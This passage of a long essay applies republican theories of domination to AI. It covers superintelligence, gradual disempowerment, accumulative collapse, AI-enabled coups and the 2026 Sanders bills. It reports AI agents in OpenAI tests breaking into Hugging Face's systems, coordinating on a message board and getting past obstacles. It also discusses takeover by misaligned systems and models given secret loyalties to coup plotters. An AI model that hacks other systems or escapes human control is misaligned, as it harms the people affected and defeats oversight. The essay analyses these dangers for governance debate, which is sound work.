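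Luck has a good answer to the point about agency, which is that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet no one thinks this stops them from being agents. Pettit's own theory also allows that a harmless machine might dominate people less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that an internal obstacle can reduce domination if it disables the powerful agent as a deep-seated neurosis would. For example, a landlord with a disabling terror of dogs loses the power to barge into a tenant's flat, at least while the tenant's dog is there.

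A superintelligence that was reliably unable to interfere with us at will would not be our master, so Sparrow's argument about freedom depends on his doubts that engineers could build one. One doubt is that the machine might hold permanently to a mistaken idea of our interests, which is a worry about misalignment. His argument therefore needs support from the safety researchers he is criticising.

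### A society of equal pets

If people lose control of AI systems that can interfere in their lives at will, their position is very close to what Pettit means by living under a master. People who fear loss of control and people who hate domination could then object to the same system for the same reason, without having to prove that it would kill anyone.

The harm would also remain if people shared power fairly among themselves and the technology stayed the same. Even if workers owned every company and citizens had an equal say in every law, they would all be equally at the machine's mercy. Other people could have provided the check on power that the Kenyan labellers and the Dutch parents needed, but redistributing power among people would not provide a check on Sparrow's machine.

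Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion under very favourable conditions. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited public office, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties. A constitution defines its powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it tries to do its job.

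Rost compares this machine with a central bank. A bank may be opaque about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governors, replace them or change its mandate, so one check can make up for the weakness of another. All of these checks require overseers who can tell whether the bank is doing well. If overseers could not judge a superintelligence's work, the checks would fail together. A legal right to override it would be of little use to people who could not exercise that right in practice. Legislators might also keep giving it new tasks because it did the earlier ones so well, and gradually lose power. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming the institution, but Rost argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the gap in ability is the source of the domination.

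Greater ability does not by itself give a machine power over people, though. Chess programs outplay every human, but people can switch them off. Sparrow's argument requires a machine that can use its intelligence to get around any restriction, an assumption he takes from the literature on existential risk. If that assumption is false, people can still restrain the machine, and it is a very powerful tool. Rost adds that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, which would help people only as long as the machines did not join forces.

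### Can software be a master?

Pettit thinks that only agents can dominate. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and so cannot be dominating agents. They think automated government could reduce domination, because it would take decisions away from officials who may be hungry, proud or in a bad mood. But they accept that an algorithm can transmit the will of its creators, for example when a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan and customers cannot challenge the result. Hamilton wants users to be able to hold both the algorithms and their developers to account. Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that the domination is between the AI system and the citizen, because people's basic liberties increasingly depend on systems that nobody can hold to account.

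Sparks and Jayaram seem to be right about systems like the Dutch risk model. The model only scored applications and had no aims of its own, so calling it the parents' master would understate the tax authority's responsibility.

An AI agent is different. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a draft for a seminar at New York University, defines an agent as any system that can reliably achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents make new plans as they go, like a local council working out how to reduce dangers to the public. Others choose from plans they already have, like lifeguards with set responses to cramp and strong currents. Pettit thinks either kind can dominate, as the lifeguards would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

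Pettit's examples are groups of people, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to meet the same test. They kept working toward passing results and got past obstacles that no one had prepared them for. Richard Seymour objects that language models have no inner life, but this would not exclude the agents, because the test concerns only goals, representations and control.

Pettit adds that dominators must be aware of their power, since people who do not know that they can interfere are not really able to. A machine might meet this condition just by representing its power and being able to use it in its plans. But if awareness requires consciousness, a superintelligence that was not conscious could control everybody without dominating anybody, though the distinction would matter little to the people it controlled.

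### Gentle giants

Defining domination by capacity risks counting far more people as dominators than the man with a gun in the park. A very strong man could overpower his neighbours, a persuasive one could talk gullible people out of their savings, and a carer could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Philosophers call this "cheap domination", and it is a problem because it makes little sense to complain of an injustice that no society could avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to narrow the definition, and whether Sparrow's machine dominates people depends on which one is used.

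| What counts as domination | A gentle giant | A kind superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Any ability to interfere at will | Dominates | Dominates |
| An ability to interfere without risking punishment | Dominates only where the law is weak | Dominates |
| Actual or attempted interference | Does not dominate | Does not dominate |
| Power that a society's norms or laws support | Does not dominate | Dominates only if society gives it authority |

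The version about punishment is the most convincing. A strong man who breaks his neighbour's arm goes to prison, so his neighbours can safely ignore his size. Sparrow's machine could interfere in every choice that mattered without being punished, which makes it about as clear an example of domination as anyone could invent. Marilyn Friedman suggested the version that requires actual or attempted interference, but under that version a kind slaveholder would not dominate his slaves either.

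Theorists such as Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan hold the last version. By their definition, a superintelligence that seized power by force would resemble Gädeke's mugger, who is not a dominator, while Rost's machine could be one because it holds public office. The definition suits slavery and patriarchy much better than it suits a takeover by something with no social standing.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who sympathises with the republicans, thinks their problem is worse than this. In his 2023 book, he argues that other people could always band together and overpower you, so on the republican definition you are always dominated. He argues that the state cannot free you from this domination, because the state and whoever checks it also have power over you. Pettit reports and answers this challenge.

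Pettit replies that an existing agent dominates you if it can interfere with you, but the possibility that such an agent will come to exist is not domination. That possibility should worry you in proportion to how probable it is. For example, drivers who follow the rules of the road can together avoid collisions, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists, so cyclists are not in their power.

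By this reasoning, a superintelligence that hasn't been built doesn't yet dominate anyone. Like people who fear extinction, republicans who want to stop it from being built still have to argue about how likely it is. Pettit's distinction also applies to weaker systems. A thousand separate AI agents that could overwhelm a company if they cooperated are only a possible group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a message board and acted on shared plans, so they were an actual group for a few days.

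### Gods, parents and husbands

Luck thinks Sparrow's argument would also condemn God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in human choices at will, and no one could overthrow him. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should then hope that God does not exist, which Luck expects many people to find hard to believe. Luck suggests that we should want only as much freedom as we can have while something good is still able to step in for the right reasons.

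Luck imagines that a decadent humanity in the distant future is about to attack every civilisation in the galaxy that might threaten its luxury. He compares a superintelligence that cannot act against human interests with one that can. The second prevents the attack, and Luck thinks the future with that one is plainly better. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

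The galactic example is persuasive, but the people in it are still unfree. It shows only that their loss of freedom is worth accepting. The comparison with parents is weaker, as Luck partly concedes. Children grow up, and in the meantime a court can remove them from a cruel home. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. Still, his argument seriously weakens Sparrow's conclusion. If domination is sometimes acceptable, then the loss of freedom, though very serious, must be weighed against the diseases cured.

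In Pettit's summary, Kolodny would base the complaint mainly on inferiority rather than domination. On this view, inferiority exists only when the people involved register the difference in power, for instance when the stronger person uses or welcomes it or the weaker one submits. Goodwill can therefore end inferiority. Pettit uses the example of Torvald and his wife Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had nothing but goodwill towards Nora, and perhaps even regretted his legal power over her, he would no longer make her his inferior, but he would still dominate her.

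Kolodny also thinks that people can be inferior only to other natural persons, which seems to rule out being inferior to a machine. His main complaint would therefore largely not apply to a kind superintelligence, although he accepts that being subject to "alien power" can be objectionable too. Readers who feel uneasy about the pets have a reason to prefer Pettit's theory, though Wozniak might reasonably prefer Kolodny's.

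### What domination leaves out about extinction

A superintelligence with the power to kill everyone would dominate people until it used that power and left nobody to dominate. Killing a person is the most complete form of interference, because it removes all her options at once. Republicans can therefore object to such a machine before it kills anyone.

Republicans would make the same objection to a kind machine as to a murderous one. In Pettit's theory, the complaint about power does not grow when the powerful become more likely to use it. He allows for a separate worry about actually suffering interference, which does grow with the probability. Only this second worry distinguishes a future in which eight billion people live as a machine's pets from one in which it kills them, and it is the ordinary fear of being killed rather than a specifically republican concern. Sparrow goes too far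 when he calls the effort to create friendly AI a distraction. If somebody builds the machine anyway, its friendliness may decide whether people live, and living people might still regain their freedom.

Many people also think that extinction would be terrible because humanity's future would be lost, even if the last generation died peacefully. Domination does not explain this well. Pettit and Kolodny are both concerned with wrongs to natural persons, and people who never exist cannot have a master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Corey Katz found that republican theory also has trouble with people who are not yet born, because it ties domination to social relations and interference with choices. Katz would define their domination by unjust harm that they cannot resist. That definition would cover later generations who have to live in a ruined climate, but not obviously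 people who are never born.

Extinction might not involve a dominator at all. Suppose the systems that manage the world's farms all learned the same wrong lesson in training, much as the coin-collecting agent learned a wrong one, and poisoned the soil. No one would have willed the famine, and none of the systems would have represented itself as having power over anyone, so by Pettit's test they would not have dominated the people who starved. A republican could blame whoever put the systems in charge without a check, but explaining why the systems failed would still require engineering.

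### An AI that obeys its owner

Sparrow's machine does what it thinks is good for people. AI companies are mostly trying instead to build systems that do what their makers or users want. If they succeeded completely, people would have no independent machine to fear, but whoever gave these systems orders would hold their power.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this problem for an AI that surpasses humans at practically every mental task and is powerful enough to dominate humanity. Such an AI may take over if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, the people who control it could take over instead, perhaps by manipulating a population into accepting them as leaders. Giving more people access would not obviously help, since any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. This second catastrophe depends on the AI's obedience, because a would-be dictator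 cannot rely on an AI that ignores his orders.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly argues that if an AI's alignment coerces people, the primary coercer is the person or organisation that set its norms. In a remark that Pettit quotes, Kolodny likewise describes the state as, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Other people would also control an obedient superintelligence. Kolodny's complaint about inferiority, which hardly applied to the kind machine, would apply in full to them.

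Perfect obedience would therefore solve misalignment without ending domination, and it could make domination much worse. Kenyan moderators can at least sue Meta, and the judges in the Dutch parents' cases eventually changed their minds. An owner whose AI could outwit every court and army would be as hard to remove as Sparrow's machine. The gap in ability that concerns Rost would lie between the owner and everyone else. But unlike Sparrow's pets, people could pass laws to restrain the owner before the machine existed.

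Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make misuse more likely, though they think some ways of aligning it need not. To reduce the danger from aligned AI, they recommend more robust systems, methods for controlling them and, especially, good governance.

Developers could also train an AI to refuse any order that would help someone seize power. But someone has to write the list of orders it refuses, and if the owner can change that list at will, the refusal protects people no better than a promise would. An AI that applied the list by its own judgement, and that no one could overrule, would be like Sparrow's machine. People would need an outside body that could enforce the list against the owner, and they would also need to be able to switch the machine off.

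## Gradual disempowerment and the claim that every AI harm comes from concentrated power

A government could in principle forbid a superintelligence, whether it is kind or obeys one owner, because it is a single thing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of losing control in which there is no single thing to forbid. Companies, governments and households replace people with AI one task at a time, because the AI is cheaper or better. Each system does roughly what its user asked. Nobody seizes power, but eventually people can no longer influence the economy or the state, and some may be unable to feed themselves.

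Kulveit and colleagues start their argument from two ways people influence society. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike and choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because businesses and governments need their work and so have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever had to live without it. They call a society "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, which is broader than the word's usual meaning for AI systems.

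### When nobody needs the workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and by the measure Kulveit and colleagues use, about 60 per cent of national output has gone to workers for over a century. Cafés depend on customers with money to spend, and most customers earn that money by working. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If AI could do almost all mental work, there would be far fewer other tasks to move to. Wages would fall as a share of the economy, and companies would earn less from making things for people and more from supplying other AI-run businesses. Strikes would put less pressure on employers, and an industry so harmful that decent people refused to work in it could use software instead.

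This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A firm that has people check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Employers can copy a program in minutes, while training a person takes years. They also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that mostly do not apply to software. Students avoid professions they think AI will take over, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and adds to the pressure to use AI. These pressures are very close to what William Clare Roberts calls impersonal domination.

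Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. They treat ideas and customs as competing to spread, much as species do. A harmful idea can spread widely, but if it ruins its followers, eventually none are left to spread it. If AI systems came to write, recommend and even consume much of our culture, a destructive idea could survive without human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point.

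The paper's example of such an idea is Sydney, a moody, hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could evolve without humans.

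The argument about governments has more historical support. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which helped push rulers to share power and pay for schools. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived on the profits of AI firms might be in the same position. It might also have automated police and soldiers, and so might not have to worry, as rulers do now, that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

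### An invented treasury

In a hypothetical country, the government collects $100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. Then AI takes over most of the work. Revenue doubles, but nearly all of it now comes from five AI firms of equal size.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages and workers' spending | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| Tax from companies | $20 billion, from twenty equal firms | $180 billion, from five equal firms |
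| Revenue lost if a strike cuts this year's wages by a tenth | 8 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Revenue lost if one firm moves abroad | 1 per cent | 18 per cent |

The government can afford to double everyone's benefits, and it does. Elections go on as before, and no one has broken a law or rigged a vote. But when the AI firms ask for cheap electricity that households also need, the finance minister has a much stronger reason to listen to them than to the unions. Schools used to pay for themselves through the taxes of educated workers, and now they are mostly an expense.

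There was a mild version of this pressure in Kenya, where the president promised Sama that nobody would take it to court again. He could justify that by saying voters needed the jobs. In the hypothetical country, the firms provide hardly any jobs, but the government itself needs the firms.

Government income from sources other than wages does not always ruin a democracy. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work, so it is only partly a counterexample. The lesson may be that countries should strengthen their institutions before they start receiving such income.

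### Why each loss makes the next one easier

The state might restrain companies through regulation, and public opinion might restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can influence each other just as effectively in harmful ways. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. AI firms could use theirs to remove the rules that keep people in jobs, and the extra profit would pay for more lobbying.

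Fixing disempowerment in one area can also create it in another. A universal basic income would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. In Pettit's terms, a payment the state can withdraw at will is a new source of domination. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content by regulating what they see, but this would give it power over what they think. It could give voters more direct control instead, but this would also give more power to whoever shaped their opinions.

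Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring that humans make critical decisions, measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, and building AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind others. They say no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

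Sharing ownership equally would help, since profits would reach everybody, but it might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that owning capital does not protect people's power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, even if all citizens held shares in AI firms, the firms' managers, or the AI systems advising them, might make every decision that mattered.

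People can lose power to machines that do as they are told, just as traffic jams form even though every car obeys its driver and no driver wants the jam. But cities can charge drivers for using busy roads, and people could likewise agree on limits to AI while they still have the power to enforce them. The argument for gradual disempowerment gives much stronger reasons to think that individuals would not stop it than that governments could not.

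### A slow build-up and a sudden collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already described a different slow route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligence abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

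Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made people distrust everything they see, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people no longer believe official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although each problem might have been manageable by itself.

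Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but she argues that the modern world is much more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption spreads, but the world recovered from it. Her scenario gives a better explanation of how a terrible collapse could happen than of why the survivors could never rebuild.

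Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms connects the two sides of the debate, which a sudden takeover scenario does not. She notes that Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If harms accumulate, some of those that concern Gebru may be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears. But Kasirzadeh includes only harms that could weaken society as a whole. The low pay of Nairobi's data labellers would hardly affect whether a power grid survived an attack, and it is unjust whether or not it contributes to an existential catastrophe.

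The two kinds of risk also need different institutions, though a country could set up both. For decisive risk, she recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do to detect dangers to the whole banking system.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people can see that something has gone badly wrong. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that could happen during a boom, with rising output, less crime and better public services. That would make it harder to notice the loss and to persuade anyone to oppose it.

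### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out politics and treat technology as though it developed by itself while people looked on. The Luddites broke the machines that threatened English textile workers in 1811, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand protection from AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which counts against a "global and permanent" loss of power.

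This is a good correction, though he overstates how much the accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes partial recoveries, and her description of surveillance includes citizens' resistance to it. The historical examples also support the accounts he criticizes. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the machine-breakers lived when employers and armies still needed large numbers of people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government with automated surveillance could stop a revolt before it began.

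Timing therefore matters, because workers who strike while companies still need them can win rules that outlast their bargaining power. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the weavers were. But they would have to act early, when many of them may still think their jobs are safe.

Figures on American pay cannot yet show whether gradual disempowerment has begun. Employees' pay and benefits have drifted down as a share of the country's income since about 1970, to roughly half. Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of 60 per cent, but their measure also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the difference doesn't mean that labour's share has fallen by ten points. The decline in employees' share began decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

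An economy that pays roughly half its income to employees still depends heavily on them. A further fall in their share would fit the theory, but it would also fit an ordinary shift of income from workers to owners, which governments have reversed before. Distinguishing the two would require evidence that politicians became less responsive to voters as wages became less important to public finances, and no one has shown that yet.

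### Coups without soldiers

A small group could use AI to take power much faster. Coup plotters today need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many plots fail because some refuse. In an AI-enabled coup, obedient AI systems would do much of the work these people do now. The plotters might be heads of government, company executives or engineers who had given a system a secret loyalty, meaning that it appeared to serve everyone but would follow their orders during the coup.

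Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this danger in a popular proposal to merge the West's leading AI projects into one. The merged project would have the most advanced systems to itself and close ties to the US government. Without competitors, it would face less pressure to sell its best systems to the people it might otherwise overpower, and fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty.

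A coup could also end in loss of control over AI. The plotters would have to trust AI systems with weapons and infrastructure, and could not ask many people to supervise the systems without revealing the plot. If the systems had goals of their own, they might take power from the plotters after the coup.

| Route to catastrophe | Pace | Who holds power at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive takeover | Sudden | A misaligned superintelligence |
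| Accumulative collapse | A slow build-up, then a sudden end | Nobody |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow throughout | Largely AI systems, or nobody in particular |
| AI-enabled coup | Sudden | A few people |

### One enemy for everyone?

In March 2023, days before the pause letter, Deogin (2023) argued in *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that all these dangers come from the power of a few companies to make decisions that affect everyone, without any oversight. On this view, it does not matter much whether language models are crude imitators of text or close to superintelligence, because companies are either imposing biased and unreliable systems on people who never agreed to them or risking everyone's lives. Deogin concluded that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety should stop attacking each other and unite against the companies.

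Deogin wanted the alliance to slow or stop AGI research, using competition law, liability, copyright suits and controls on computing power. Deogin gave the example of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), where much smaller coalitions had held up development for a decade.

This is often right about who makes the decisions. OpenAI alone chose how much risk its tests would impose on Hugging Face, and Meta could end more than a thousand jobs in Nairobi by cancelling a contract. But it was a state that ruined the Dutch parents, and its tax authority introduced the risk model in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. Deogin mentions governments but thinks they usually adopt AI because of hype from the same few companies, and that hype cannot explain a simple scoring model from 2013. Nor does anyone's power explain why Amsterdam's model became biased against the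 opposite groups after it was corrected.

The essay also argues that both kinds of harm would end if the companies stopped developing AI and people stopped deploying it. That is true, but it shows only that the harms require AI, not that they require concentrated power. If a thousand small cooperatives were building the same systems, stopping would end the harms too.

Gradual disempowerment is even harder for the theory to explain. It could begin with ordinary firms, not necessarily large ones, each making a sensible choice about staffing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most discussion of AI and inequality is about power gathering in a small group of people. They want readers to also consider that much of this power may pass to AI systems "at the expense of humans". The chief executives could then lose their influence as well.

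The size of the danger also affects which policy makes sense. Wind farms kill some birds, but few people would ban them for that reason. If AI's harms were like that, better rules would make more sense than a halt. A halt is much easier to justify if the technology might kill everyone. Two people who both want to restrain AI companies may therefore disagree about whether to regulate a product or forbid it because they disagree about how large the danger is, which is the question Deogin hoped they could set aside.

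### One developer or ten

Spreading power more widely might not make people safer, although it should if every AI harm came from concentrated power. Suppose that each AI developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With ten developers, the chance that all of them avoid disaster is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 18 per cent, nine times the risk with one developer, even though no developer has become more careless.

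The result changes if the developers affect each other:

- If all ten use the same method and it either fails everywhere or nowhere, the total risk stays at 2 per cent.
- If competition makes them hurry and each one's risk rises to 3 per cent, the total reaches about 26 per cent.
- If they expose each other's mistakes and share solutions, each one's risk might fall. It would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent for ten developers to be as safe as one.

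Forethought takes the last possibility seriously. Rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. But such incentives seem unlikely to produce a tenfold reduction, and Hugging Face had already suffered a break-in when METR examined OpenAI's agents.

This calculation counts only accidents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single developer also has a 10 per cent chance of helping somebody set up a permanent dictatorship, and that with ten developers the chance is 1 per cent. The combined risk is then about 12 per cent with one developer and 19 per cent with ten, so one is still safer. But if the single developer's chance of producing a dictatorship is 20 per cent, its combined risk rises to about 22 per cent, and ten developers are safer. No one knows these probabilities well enough to say which case is closer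 to the truth.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably be bad because it would concentrate power, but it calls the question very uncertain. A merger would remove competition between Western companies, but it might provoke China to move faster. The merged project's rules could include checks and balances, but a project with enough power could ignore them. A company with rivals, by contrast, has to keep offering people access to its systems to survive.

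### Fewer dangerous systems

Deogin could fairly answer that the essay argued for less development, not for ten developers. That would avoid much of the dilemma. If a government allowed only two developers and inspected them so closely that each had a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk would be about 1 per cent, half that of the single unsupervised developer, and neither would have a monopoly. The inspectors would need a good deal of power, so someone would have to check them too, but they would not need to own a superintelligence.

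Another reply is that competition is part of the power structure. When ten AI companies race each other for customers and investors, power is still not fairly shared, because the public has no say in whether they race. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues against such races in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He warns that rapid development is leading companies to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the race between countries mathematically as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and the risk of disaster. Its results suggest that the incentives will keep favouring speed.

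This reply is sound and makes the domination view more plausible, but it changes Deogin's claim. Companies race because none of them has enough power to set the pace alone. If monopoly and competition are both the problem, "concentrated power" is the wrong name for it. A better name would be power that the people at risk cannot check, which a monopolist, a group of rivals or a state could hold. That description also fits the Dutch tax authority, but it still does not explain why a system learns a goal that nobody chose.

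The broader description allows for an alliance, since a union and a safety researcher could both support inspections, liability and a limit on the most powerful systems. They might disagree if a government offered to close every private laboratory and continue the work in one public one. People who mainly fear accidents might accept, because with fewer laboratories there would be fewer chances for something to go wrong. But those who are mainly afraid of a dictatorship would want to know who could dismiss the laboratory's director, and whether anyone still could once its AI was running the police.

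## Two bills from Bernie Sanders in 2026

In 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator from Vermont, introduced two bills that a union and a safety researcher could both support. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the building of AI data centres. That bill deals mostly with jobs, energy costs and local consent, which are the domination view's usual concerns. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, in a bill that deals mostly with loss of control.

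### The data-centre bill

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- government policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the American public shares in the companies' wealth
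- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies
- the communities around a proposed data centre can approve or reject it
- data centres create union jobs at prevailing wages.

The bill begins with ten findings about the dangers of AI, most of them remarks by well-known people in business and technology. Six concern jobs, including a report that Jeff Bezos plans to replace at least 600,000 Amazon warehouse workers with robots. Only one, from Geoffrey Hinton, gives odds of extinction, which he puts at "10 to 20 percent". A second list of findings, on calls for caution, includes all four questions from the 2023 pause letter. Sanders thus combined the letter's concerns with many of the labour demands it had lacked.

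The two sponsors also stressed different harms. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, Ocasio-Cortez pointed to surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electricity bills. Sanders complained that a few "oligarchs" were making decisions about the economy, democracy and the future of humanity.

The conditions work better as a bargaining position than as a legal test. Taken literally, they require a guarantee that AI will never put anyone out of work, which no government could give. But Congress could pass a law lifting the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because any Congress can repeal an earlier one's laws. In practice, the moratorium would give an industry that badly wants more data centres a reason to accept rules it would otherwise resist.

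It would also leave every existing data centre running. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from computers OpenAI already had, and most of the agents used a model the company never planned to release. Neither a halt to construction nor a review of products before release would have stopped them.

### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", a phrase that combines both views. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they gave the July break-in as a reason and said that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems.

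Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outthinks people in most fields or tasks, or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

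Work on other advanced systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations, would pause while the government set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

The bills also differ in how they would end, who would enforce them and what they would do about other countries.

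| Clause | Data-centre bill | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|
| End | Congress passes a law that expressly lifts the moratorium | The pause ends once the department has its staff and clear rules, but the ban is permanent |
| Enforcement | The energy secretary can inspect sites and issue subpoenas | The department monitors advanced systems and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence |
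| Punishment | No fines or prison terms of its own | Up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Other countries | No exports of chips for AI use to countries without comparable laws | International agreements and export controls |

The rule for ending the pause gives the president a good deal of power. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it sooner by quickly appointing friends of the industry and letting them write weak rules.

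### Applying the definitions

The bill defines a data centre mostly by physical features that inspectors could measure. A site counts if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. A large enough physics supercomputer would therefore count even if it never ran AI. A site of any size also counts if its owner uses it for AI "at scale", a term the bill does not define.

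The threshold for the pause is also fairly easy to check, since engineers can work out in advance how many operations a training run will take. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. But the number of operations doesn't measure what a system can do. As training methods improve, companies will be able to build equally dangerous systems with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold will miss them.

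Superintelligence is much harder to recognise. An official deciding whether a system beats people in most domains would need to list the domains and choose which people to compare it with. A model might beat the average adult at most office work and still lose to the best specialist in every field.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they later introduced requires a system to do better than people. On the day they announced the ban, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, Astra might match people at almost any mental task, so it would fall under the summary's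 definition but not clearly under the bill's.

The alternative definition avoids this comparison, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Examiners could test for parts of that ability, such as hacking or persuasion, but would then have to guess whether those abilities together would be enough.

The list of precursor traits is meant to cover systems before anyone has to make that guess, but it may cover far too many. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that one listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors had said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By their own description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current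 models. It would also punish possession of such a system, and reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Hugging Face, which used a freely downloadable model to analyse the July attack, might have broken the law if that model had any of the six traits.

Schlangen is right about the wording. Read literally, the capacity to deceive humans would cover any chatbot that can bluff at poker. Sanders might welcome a ban on the most powerful current models, but Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Congress could fix much of this problem by setting a measurable level for each trait, such as by banning systems that can break into a well-defended network without human help.

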